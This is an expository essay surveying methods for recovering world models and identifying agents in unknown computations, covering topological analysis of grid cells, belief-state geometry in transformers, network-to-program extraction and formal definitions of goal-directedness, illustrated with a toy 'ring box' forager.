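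The subtitle of their paper suggests that video models "know more than they show". In November 2026, Ghorbani questioned the comparison behind that idea in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*. At each step, a diffusion model calculates an estimate of the finished result from the same activity that the probes read. A probe may do better on the activity than on the estimate only because the information is easier to extract there. Ghorbani tested models that generate human movement from text, where he could calculate the physics of every estimate exactly. When he tuned all the probes equally well, adding a layer's activity to the estimate improved readings of balance and flight by at most 0.01. Early in the process, one model's layers contained some information that its estimate didn't yet show, but this advantage shrank as the model removed the noise.

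Ghorbani also found that the compressed clip in the video model Wan 2.1 contains information about plausibility. Linear probes miss this information at first but can read it after one fixed non-linear step. Esmati and colleagues had studied a model from the same family, so their score of 50 percent probably reflects the limits of linear probes rather than a lack of information about physics in the input. Whether the model's information about plausibility counts as learned then depends on whether that extra step is still simple.

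## How can a world be recovered when nobody knows what it contains?

Without a record of the true world, the finders of an unknown device have to look for structure in the device's own states, such as a shape, a symmetry or a moving pattern. Every such search depends on an assumption about how the device stores its world, and if that assumption is wrong, the finders can see structure that doesn't exist.

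### A ring and a torus

Suppose researchers record 22 neurons in a mouse for half an hour. They can treat the 22 firing rates at each moment as the coordinates of a point in 22-dimensional space, so the recording becomes a cloud of points. If the neurons together track one quantity that wraps around, such as compass direction, the cloud should form a closed loop, though the loop may be crumpled.

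*Persistent homology* can detect such a loop without anyone having to see it. A computer puts a small ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. Neighbouring balls merge, and at some radius they may form a ring around an empty middle, which fills in as the balls keep growing. The computer records the radii at which each hole appears and closes. Real holes stay open over a wider range of radii than accidental gaps do. A ring has one connected piece and one lasting loop. A torus, the surface of a doughnut, has one piece, two loops (one around the ring and one around the tube) and one enclosed cavity.

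Mice have head-direction cells, each of which fires most when the animal faces a particular direction. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* analyzes published recordings of these cells, treating their joint activity at each moment as a point. The points formed a ring both when the mice were awake and during REM sleep. For one mouse with 22 recorded cells, the researchers fitted a closed curve to the points, and each point's position along the curve closely followed the mouse's head angle. They needed the true angle only to choose where on the curve to start and which way to go around it. In deeper sleep, the points formed a cone instead of a ring because the overall level of activity also varied.

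Grid cells are a harder case because each one fires at many places on the floor, arranged in a regular triangular pattern. Cells with the same spacing form a module. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and analysed six modules of 65 to 149 grid cells each. All six had the four lasting features of a torus while the rats foraged in an open box. As a control, they shifted each cell's spikes in time by a random amount, which preserved the cell's own rhythm but destroyed its coordination with the others. In 1,000 shuffles, no feature lasted as long as the real ones. The torus also appeared while the rats slept and weren't moving around, in five modules during rapid eye movement sleep and in four during deeper sleep.

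A module of grid cells responds the same way at places one grid spacing apart, so its code wraps around in two directions even though the floor doesn't. Someone who had only the recordings could recover the torus and wrongly conclude that the animal lived on one.

Gardner and colleagues used the rats' positions to pick out the grid cells. An investigator who didn't know which cells to group together would have had much more trouble finding the torus. The team also reduced the data to six dimensions, partly because the torus showed up most clearly there. The shuffled data went through the same reduction, so the reduction alone can't have produced the torus. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that rhythms in the cells' firing also play a key role in making the torus appear.

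Counting holes doesn't always identify the shape, because a sphere with two loops of string attached has the same count as a torus. According to *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, the count is enough when the cloud is a surface that is two-dimensional everywhere, has no edges or singular points, and has two distinct sides. Gardner and colleagues checked further by calculating two angles for each moment and showing that nearly every cell fired at a single place on the resulting torus.

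Persistent homology assumes that similar states of the world produce similar activity. If they don't, it will miss the world's shape. The ring box violates this assumption, because moving the forager by one cell can flip almost any set of wires. The method can also find a ring that has nothing to do with space, since anything that repeats smoothly, such as breathing, produces one.

### Finding the ring in the ring box

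An investigator who can set the ring box's wires can obtain its full table of 256 transitions. To find the forager and its food in the table, she needs the mixing table $M$, or one equivalent to it. There are about $5.3 \times 10^{18}$ candidates, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 170,000 years. If she suspects that each wire is a parity of hidden bits, she can look for the hidden bits one at a time. Each hidden bit must be a parity of some set of wires, and eight wires have only 255 non-empty sets.

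She can begin with the part of the world that doesn't depend on anything else. Exactly one of the 255 parities flips at every tick from every pattern, and it is the lower bit of the counter. The 256 patterns fall into groups of 64 and 192 that never mix. If a second parity also flipped at every tick, the sum of the two would never change, and it would instead divide the patterns into two separate halves of 128. She then finds exactly one parity that changes only on ticks when the first parity is 1. Together the two count 0, 1, 2, 3 and start again, so she has found a four-state factor of the box that advances by itself.

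Next she looks for symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling $S$ of the patterns that leaves the transition rule $T$ unchanged:

$$S(T(w)) = T(S(w)) \quad\text{for every pattern } w.$$

The world has an eight-fold symmetry, since rotating the forager and food together by any number of cells changes nothing that matters. But the table has 64 symmetries, because each of the two groups of patterns can rotate separately. Only four of the 64 can be written so that each new wire value is a parity of old ones, perhaps with a fixed flip. These four rotate both groups together by zero, two, four or six cells. The four-cell rotation is the easiest to find because it flips the same set of wires in every state. To get a rotation by one cell, she looks for a symmetry that gives the two-cell rotation when applied twice. There are two families of these, and she chooses the one that turns both groups by the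 same amount because the other needs a more complicated formula.

If she now treats patterns that differ only by a rotation as the same, the 256 patterns reduce to 32 classes, eight for each value of the counter. These eight are the possible gaps between forager and food. From most of them, the gap shrinks with each tick until it reaches zero, and then it jumps.

To separate the food from the forager, she can look for parities that rarely change. Fifteen parities keep their value in at least 224 of the 256 transitions, and none of the others does so in more than 200. Seven of the fifteen involve only the food's position. The other eight are by-products of the way the forager and the counter change together. Each step takes the forager from an odd cell to an even one or back, and the counter also alternates between odd and even, so the parity of their lowest bits stays constant while the forager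 walks. The two steadiest parities, which hold in 248 transitions, are both by-products, so someone who took the steadiest bits to be an object would identify one that doesn't exist.

The symmetry removes most of the false candidates. A position on the ring needs three bits, and a one-cell rotation must move it by one cell. Only two ways of choosing three bits from the fifteen parities satisfy this. Under the correct choice, the forager always walks towards the food. The other choice puts the food half a turn away from its true position in half of all states, so the forager appears to walk sometimes to the food and sometimes to the cell opposite. The two choices agree everywhere in the settled loops, so she can't distinguish them by watching the settled box. With the full table, she can pick the one with the simpler rule and then use the gap to find the forager's position.

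All this takes thousands of checks rather than $5.3 \times 10^{18}$, but it depends on the guess about parities. If she allowed any labelling, four different counters would fit equally well, because the cycle could start at a different point in each group of patterns. She would also have no reason to prefer the true rotation to the lopsided one. Even with the guess, she can learn from the table only that something closes in on something else, and she has to supply the words "forager" and "food" herself.

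### Objects that nobody described

Larger simulated worlds have too many states to tabulate, but many of them have a layout in space, which offers another way to recover them. The standard test case is a cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and its neighbours'. In the one below, each 1 moves right if the next cell is empty, like a car in a single lane.

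| Tick | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 **1 1** 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 0 **1 1** 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 **1 1** 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |

Every car that can move goes right, but the traffic jam, in bold, moves left. The jam is made of different cars and cells from one tick to the next, and it isn't part of the rule.

An earlier method by James Crutchfield and James Hanson finds such things by first working out the background. They called a region a *domain* if it has a repeating pattern, perhaps with some randomness, that the automaton's rule preserves. Here the domain is the alternation of 0 and 1. A simple scanner then reads along each row and marks every place where the pattern breaks. These marks show the moving particles and their collisions.

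Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, dropped the need to analyse the rule. They applied the idea of causal states to each point in space and time. A point's past *light cone* contains every earlier cell value that could have influenced it, along with its own value, and its future light cone contains every later value that it could influence. Two past cones $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ belong to the same *local causal state* if they give the same probabilities for the future cone $L^+$:

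$$P(L^+ \mid \ell_i) = P(L^+ \mid \ell_j).$$

A computer can estimate these states from recordings and colour every point by its state. Domains are then regular tilings of colours, and a coherent structure is a local break in the tiling. On the simplest one-dimensional automata, the domains and structures closely matched those found by the older method. Rupe and Crutchfield criticise simpler filters that only highlight unusual places, because such filters can't distinguish between kinds of structure.

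The method assumes that influence travels at a limited speed, that the same rule holds everywhere, and that the investigator knows which cells are neighbours. With a chip's memory, she could meet the last condition only if the program happened to store adjacent places at adjacent addresses. If the cells were in scrambled order, the light cones would contain the wrong cells and the states would be meaningless. If one stretch of the row followed a different rule, its border could look like an object that never moves.

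In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano outlines a related approach of searching for the reason behind particular correlations in a model's output. For example, if two distant sensors in an automaton keep going off a fixed time apart, the reason may be a pattern that travels from one to the other. The investigator then has evidence of an object she has never seen directly.

A program that can find breaks in the background still needs a way to find concepts such as "tree" or "car". The LessWrong post *an introduction to modular induction and some attempts to* examines how a program could divide a world into reusable parts that people would recognise. Its first proposal covers patterns that never change in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton. The program would store each repeated pattern once, as a prototype, and replace every copy with a pointer to it. Prototypes may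 contain other prototypes, so a "beehive with tail" can reuse the "beehive". The program would keep the shortest such description of the grid.

This works only for exact copies, and no two oak trees match atom for atom. The post therefore tries a looser cost for each concept:

$$K(P) + \sum_i \bigl(K(I_i \mid P) + c_i\bigr).$$

Here $K(P)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the prototype $P$, $K(I_i \mid P)$ is the length of the shortest program that turns the prototype into the instance $I_i$, and $c_i$ covers details such as where the instance is. The total length is smallest when there is a single concept with a single instance, the entire world. One big program can share code between all its parts, so dividing it up never makes it shorter. The post describes several attempts to fix this, none of which worked. Compression alone therefore won't reveal objects. The investigator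 also has to restrict how the parts may fit together, which means deciding in advance what kind of thing can count as an object.

### The shape of a belief

Language models have no obvious layout in space, but there is a theory about what shape to look for in their activity. A *hidden Markov model* is a machine that moves between hidden states at random and emits a symbol at each move. Someone who sees only the symbols can hold a *belief state*, which is a list of probabilities for the hidden states. If $\eta$ is the present belief and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving between states, the belief after seeing $x$ is

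$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where the bottom line makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who has seen nothing gives each stage a probability of one third. Then she sees a 1. The "1" stage always emits it and the random stage does so half the time, so the machine was twice as likely to have been at the "1" stage. She now believes, with probability 2/3, that the random bit comes next, and with probability 1/3 that a 0 does.

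A belief about which of three states a machine is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For some machines, the beliefs that follow every possible sequence of symbols form a fractal in that triangle. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on the output of one such machine and found the fractal on a plane within the network's 64-dimensional activity. When they shuffled which belief went with which activity, the fractal collapsed to a point. A different machine had 36 belief states that often gave the same prediction for the next symbol, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances inside the network, while distances between next-symbol predictions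 accounted for 31 percent.

The researchers found the plane with a probe trained on the correct beliefs, so the experiment shows what to look for but not how to find it without labels. Ordinary language models also may not have the same structure. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that the hidden machine determined the whole toy language, and real text doesn't arise that way. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, note that training a transformer to predict the next word doesn't guarantee a belief state, because the transformer can always look back at earlier words. They add a second training objective that encourages it to form one.

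Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B without labels. Levinson took 16,384 features of one layer from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Levinson then grouped features that pointed into similar subspaces and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The method recovered all five known hidden processes in a toy network, though only moderately well. It produced 13 candidate groups in Gemma.

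Such a triangle can appear even when the network isn't representing a mixture of beliefs, because several features may each respond to a different region of some smooth variable and together trace a triangle. Levinson calls this a *tiling artifact*. He tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the next word better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three control groups made from random features did.

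Levinson then pushed the network's activity towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. The best score, 0.42, came from a group that seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, but this was only slightly better than the 0.36 scored by a random group. The same group had failed the prediction test in the interior of its triangle, where a mixture should matter most. Two other groups passed both prediction tests, but the judge couldn't identify their corners reliably enough for a steering test. No candidate passed every test, so I'd treat all 13 as unconfirmed leads.

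A network can also impose structure of its own. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes running in parallel, with each combination of their outputs merged into one of 432 symbols. A network would need $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions to track all the joint possibilities, but only $5 \times 2 = 10$ to track each process separately. The trained network used about ten, in separate subspaces, although nothing in its input marked the five parts. This result is encouraging for anyone trying to find a world's parts.

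But when the researchers linked the processes so that they no longer separated cleanly, the network still represented them as separate at first, which made it less accurate, and added dimensions only later. An investigator who examined such a network early in training would find independent parts that the world doesn't have.

### From a network to a program

The most complete label-free recovery so far ends in readable code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS for recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from each step to the next. MIPS works as follows:

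1. It trains many networks on a task and keeps the smallest one that makes no mistakes.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing what the network does, for example by rotating the hidden state so that its components interact as little as possible.
3. It looks for clusters in the hidden states and turns them into bits or whole numbers.
4. It lists how the clusters follow one another and searches for the shortest formula that gives the same list.

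When the network added two binary numbers, its hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. On other tasks the clusters lay on a stretched grid because the network was storing whole numbers on a different scale. For instance, if the hidden values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values are $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5.

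MIPS produced a fully correct Python program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples but missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The researchers had discarded any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the score measures how often MIPS could extract an algorithm from a network that had learned one. MIPS also trained the networks itself and chose the simplest, whereas someone who finds a sealed device has to take its network as it is.

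Reading clusters as bits is a guess, because four clusters could be two bits or four phases of a cycle, as in the ring box's counter. MIPS tries every assignment of bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Two bits allow 24 assignments and three allow 40,320. The ring box's eight bits allow more than $10^{500}$, far more than the number of parity mixings. A correct program may also use variables that the original network never separated, since MIPS checks only the output.

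### Rules that are wrong but good enough

Some AI agents are built to contain a world model, with one part that turns observations into an internal state and another that predicts the next internal state after each action. It would be natural to read the world's rules from the second part. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether this would work. They call a model *faithful* if its internal state preserves everything about the world's state and its predictions agree with what it later infers from observation. In symbols, the second condition is

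$$\hat f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1},$$

where $z_t$ is the internal state, $a_t$ the action and $\hat f$ the learned rule.

An investigator can check this condition without labels. She lets the model predict many steps ahead from one internal state, then compares the result with the state the model infers from the real observations. A score of 100 percent means perfect agreement. A useless model can also score high, because an internal state that hardly changes is easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had to train probes on the true positions and speeds to check that the internal state preserves the world's state.

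The researchers tested three well-known designs on three simple simulated machines, including a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. None of the models that learned from images was faithful. In one version of the cart task, a design called TD-MPC2 received a single image along with the true speeds. It earned a reward of 865, against 878 when given the full state directly, but its predictions 30 steps ahead scored 5 percent, against 83 percent. TD-MPC2 also learns which situations and actions are good, and this knowledge apparently made up for the poor predictions. When the researchers removed it from image-trained versions and planned with the learned prediction rule alone, performance on the pole tasks fell sharply. Someone who extracted that rule from a successful agent would have recovered a world that doesn't behave like the one the agent was trained in.

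The models did poorly partly because a single image doesn't show speed. But they also did poorly when no information was missing. In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the cart's complete state through reversible scrambling layers and gave the result to a design called LeWM. It solved the task with one layer but failed with two or more, although every input still determined the state exactly.

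## What would make part of a simulated world an agent?

An investigator who has recovered the ring box's world knows that it contains two positions on a ring and that one keeps closing in on the other. To show that the moving one is an agent, she has to find the boundary between it and the rest of the world, then determine whether it is pursuing a goal. Most definitions of agency do not cover how to find that boundary. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) assumes "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, which is reasonable for a robot on a table but not for eight unlabelled wires.

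### Drawing the boundary

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. For an animal, the influences run roughly like this:

outside world → senses → inside → muscles → outside world

The senses and muscles form the blanket. Anyone who knows their state learns nothing more about the inside by examining the outside:

$$P(\text{inside}\mid\text{blanket},\text{outside}) = P(\text{inside}\mid\text{blanket}).$$

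The neuroscientist Karl Friston used such blankets in his account of living organisms, but almost everything has one. In a cellular automaton, influence passes only between neighbouring cells. So given any patch's starting state and the history of the cells around its edge, the rest of the grid adds no information about what happens inside. This is true even of an empty patch, which therefore has as good a blanket as a moving creature.

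A statistical blanket is also easy to mistake for a physical one. In a recording of one of the ring box's settled loops, the positions of the forager and food form a perfect statistical blanket around the counter, because the counter's value can be worked out from the gap between them. Yet neither position ever affects the counter. The forager has nothing for a blanket to enclose, because its only variable is its position, which the food's position affects directly.

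*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) raises the separate problem of how to follow an entity through time. Friston's blankets, like most filters for finding structures, pick out objects at one moment, and someone then has to match them with those at the next. In the Game of Life, for example, small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. If two collide and one comes out, these methods don't determine whether it is one of the original two.

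Biehl's solution is to look for patterns that already extend through time. A pattern in his sense is a list of particular values at particular places and times, and it is an entity if every part of it makes the other parts more probable. Living things have this property, since half a cat is much rarer than a whole one. To test a pattern, he divides it into parts and calculates

$$\log_2\frac{p(\text{whole})}{p(\text{part}_1)\times p(\text{part}_2)\times\cdots}.$$

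He repeats this for every possible division and keeps the lowest result, which must be above zero.

Suppose a memory cell holds a random bit forever. The pattern "1 at noon and 1 at one o'clock" has probability 1/2, while the probabilities of its two parts multiply to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The logarithm of the ratio is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, so the persisting bit is an entity. If we add the noon reading of an unrelated cell, the longer pattern has probability 1/4, and the probabilities of the original pattern and the new reading also multiply to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The logarithm is now zero, so the two cells together are not an entity.

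The calculation soon becomes impractical, because a pattern of ten values can be divided in 115,974 ways, and Biehl worked out full examples only for systems of two variables. He also notes that soap bubbles meet the criterion, so an entity needn't be an agent. In the ring box, the criterion doesn't separate the forager from its food. If all 64 states of the two settled loops are equally likely, the forager, food and counter at any one moment form a single entity, because however the investigator divides them, the combination is at least twice as probable as it would be if the parts were independent. That grouping is reasonable, since everything in the box moves in step, but to test for agency she has to separate the forager from its food herself.

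### Agent or device?

Many definitions of agency start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from its beliefs and desires. The physical stance instead predicts the system from its parts and the laws of physics. On this view, a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance helps predict it. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path, which Newton's laws predict directly. But for a program that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a short and useful description, while the program's weights look like a huge list of arbitrary numbers. Dennett considered the thermostat a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "it wants the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

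Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. A *device* is any rule that maps what a system has experienced to what it does next. An *agent* is a system that chooses whatever best serves some goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. Let $M_d$ be the average probability that a list of devices gives to the observed behaviour, and $M_g$ the average for a list of agents. If both explanations start with equal odds, then by Bayes' rule

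$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}.$$

The researchers tested the method on a triangle moving through a maze with four coloured balloons. The possible devices chose each move based on the last move and the kind of cell in front, and each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were over 900 to one that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Because the result depends on which explanations are compared, the triangle looked like a device until the researchers added agents that sometimes change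 their goals, and then the odds overwhelmingly favoured an agent.

In the ring box's clockwise loop, the forager repeats a cycle of four moves, three steps and a pause. With three options for each move (clockwise, anticlockwise or stay), specifying the cycle takes $4\times\log_2 3\approx 6.3$ bits. We could instead describe the forager as heading for the food. If the possible goals are the eight cells at a fixed distance from the food, this takes four bits, three to name the goal and one to specify which way to go when both routes are equally long. Both descriptions are short and predict every move, so watching for longer doesn't change the difference in length between them.

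An intervention can distinguish the explanations. Suppose the forager is at cell 2 and the food is at cell 4. The investigator moves the food to cell 0, behind the forager. The clockwork explanation predicts a step to cell 3, but the forager turns round, steps to cell 1, and reaches the food on the next step.

The clockwork explanation is now ruled out, and a device has to specify a move for every combination of positions. An arbitrary table of 64 moves takes $64\times\log_2 3\approx 101$ bits, compared with four for the goal. But a list with one move for each of the eight possible gaps takes only about 13 bits. A rule of the form "step clockwise if the food is between 1 and $g$ cells ahead, otherwise anticlockwise, and stay if you are on it" takes only three bits, enough to choose $g$ from 0 to 7, and with $g=4$ it describes the forager exactly. So whether the forager is an obvious agent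 or a borderline case like the thermostat depends on whether we compare the goal with the full table or with this short rule.

Listing all possible programs doesn't solve this. Orseau and colleagues point out that some of these programs contain a goal and a planner, so describing any agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount to the length of the description. They suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run.

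### If its moves had different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a method like Orseau's, which considers only what a system actually does, could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They define an agent as a system that would change its *policy*, the rule by which it acts, if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

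Their basic example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it intended only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 percent of the time. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will start choosing left. Adapting in this way is what makes it an agent.

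Similar experiments show what the mouse wants. If the experimenters make finding cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that a full set of such experiments identifies every decision and every goal, provided the agents respond optimally to each change and some other conditions hold. One of these conditions is that no two agents have the same goal. In their example of a robot helping a human, the procedure attributes all the decisions to a single agent, so it might also identify two foragers hunting as a team as one agent.

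To apply this test to the ring box, the investigator reverses the effects of the forager's moves, so that a step meant to go clockwise goes anticlockwise. The forager is at 2 and the food at 4. The forager tries to step clockwise twice, landing on 1 and then 0. From there both ways round are equally long, and the forager tries clockwise again, landing on 7. The anticlockwise route to the food is now shorter, so the forager tries to go that way and returns to 0. It then moves between 0 and 7 forever, on the far side of the ring from the food. It never adapts to the reversal, so it isn't an agent by this definition.

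The result changes if the process that made the forager is part of the system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, in most AI systems trained by reward, the policy is frozen after training and fails the test, but the training process passes. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That seems right, but it is little help with an unknown computation whose makers are gone, because the investigator can include the creation process only if it also runs inside the computation, as learning or evolution might.

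Another difficulty is that the ring box has no variable for the move the forager *chooses*. Its rule computes the next position directly from the two present positions. The investigator has to add a "chosen move" variable before she can reverse the move's effect without changing the choice. Without that variable, the same edit to the rule could equally be a change in the forager's policy. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make a related objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", which set how other variables behave, and the same causal model can contain an agent with the labels and none without them. Kenton and colleagues also say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables in the model. If the modeller leaves out what an agent really wants, the method treats the steps leading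 to it as the goal.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) nonetheless builds on this definition for present-day AI systems, because the definition is about how a system functions and doesn't require experience.

### Reading beliefs and goals into a machine

A forager with reversed moves could be a perfectly rational agent with a mistaken view of the world. This is how it would come out on the definition that Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose. A POMDP, or *partially observable Markov decision process*, is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden. The decision-maker receives clues about it, chooses actions and earns rewards. A machine with states $m$ counts as solving the problem if an investigator can find a map $\psi$ that assigns a belief to each state and meets two conditions:

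- When the machine receives an input, its new state must stand for the belief that Bayes' rule would give.
- Its output $\omega(m)$ must be the best action for its present belief, so that $\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m))$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

Biehl and Virgo give an example of a machine whose state is a number from 0 to 1. It outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and two odd-looking formulas update the number after each input. One formula takes it from 0 to 0.25 when the input is 1. The number turns out to be the probability that a hidden variable has the value 1. At 0, the machine is certain that the value is 2. In the matching decision problem, after output 1, the hidden value is then equally likely to become 1 or 2, and it produces input 1 with probability 1/5 or 3/5 respectively. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the value 1 is

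$$\frac{\frac12\times\frac15}{\frac12\times\frac15+\frac12\times\frac35}=\frac14.$$

The other updates match too, and 0.1188 is the point at which the best action changes.

The ring box's forager has no internal state that could stand for a belief. Suppose its makers had given it a small memory that stores the gap it has just seen between itself and the food, and had made each step depend on this memory. It would behave as before. An investigator could then interpret a stored 3 as certainty that the food is three cells clockwise, and interpret the forager as receiving a reward for reaching the food. The belief would update correctly and each step would be the best one, so this forager would be an agent.

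The forager is still an agent after someone reverses its moves, because the definition concerns only the machine, not its surroundings. When the forager tries to step clockwise, it expects a gap of 2 but sees a gap of 4. The model attributed to it rules out that reading, and Biehl and Virgo place no condition on how a machine responds to inputs that its model rules out. Its beliefs about its own steps are wrong but consistent.

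The definition excludes any system that only approximates Bayes' rule, which probably includes every animal, but otherwise it excludes very little. For any machine that follows a fixed rule, we can define a world that is a copy of the machine, in which the best action in each state is whatever the machine does there. The machine then has correct beliefs about this world and always acts optimally in it. Clockwork therefore qualifies as easily as the forager, much as Putnam's rock qualified as a computer. Since some decision problem fits every such machine, the useful claim is that a simple one fits, with hidden states that correspond to things in the simulated world.

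*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) continues this line of work but interprets only a system's outward behaviour, not its internal states. On that approach, the forager wouldn't need the added memory.

### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues return to Dennett's idea of prediction but give a score instead of a yes or no. They compare how well a goal predicts a system's choices with how well random guessing does. An agent may pursue a goal competently or badly, so they consider every level of competence, represented by a number $\beta$. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action $d$ in situation $s$ is proportional to $e^{\beta U(d,s)}$, where $U$ is the expected value of the action for that goal. This is the least specific prediction for a given level of success. If there are $n$ possible actions, the score is

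$$\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac1n\right].$$

Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and walks towards it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2=-0.50$. Guessing evenly between the two directions gives $\ln\tfrac12=-0.69$. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. The forager has three possible moves, so each step with one best move adds $\ln3\approx1.10$.

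The reversed forager also scores 1.10 for each step of its retreat. The measure does not distinguish a system that reliably chooses the worst action from one that reliably chooses the best, because both are equally predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident. They add that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

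In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a small grid to a goal while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to three and took the best policy for each version. The score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8 because more policies do well when the goal is easy, which makes success weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. When they used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the score hardly changed, from 34.3 to 33.6. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the official one.

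The search for goals makes this method attractive for an unknown world, but the investigator still has to choose which variables the goals may be about. If they may be about the system's own actions, every system with a fixed policy gets the highest score, because taking those actions can itself count as the goal. If the variables leave out what the system pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. She doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead, though. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through certain nearer variables, it scores at least as high for goals about those variables as for goals about the outcome. The method also requires experiments, because she can't tell from recordings alone what other policies would have achieved.

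*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure of goal-directedness can be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. If there is cheese, it is still unclear whether the mouse wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Other researchers have tried to avoid some of these problems. Everitt and colleagues first measure what a system is able to do, then how much of that ability it uses for a given task. Xu and Rivera train a classifier on the internal activity of systems that learned from either sparse or frequent rewards, and treat those that learned from sparse rewards as goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that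 this classifier relies on examples somebody has already classified.

### What the disagreement shows

The forager with reversed moves is not an agent according to Kenton and colleagues, a rational but misinformed one according to Biehl and Virgo (if it has a memory), and, while it retreats, a strongly goal-directed one on MacDermott's score. All of them have the full transition table and agree on the facts, but they classify the forager differently because "agent" is shorthand for several predictions that happen to coincide for people and most animals. For example, the prediction that the forager will find the food wherever somebody puts it is true, but the prediction that it will find the food even if its legs start working backwards is false.

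Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. That is probably correct, but it is less of a problem for an investigator than it sounds, because how well a model fits is a matter of fact once she has specified the model and the alternatives. For example, anyone with access to the computation can check whether the food's position predicts a variable's next move, including after interventions on the food. The claim that the variable is an agent can be checked only if she also says which changes it would cope with.

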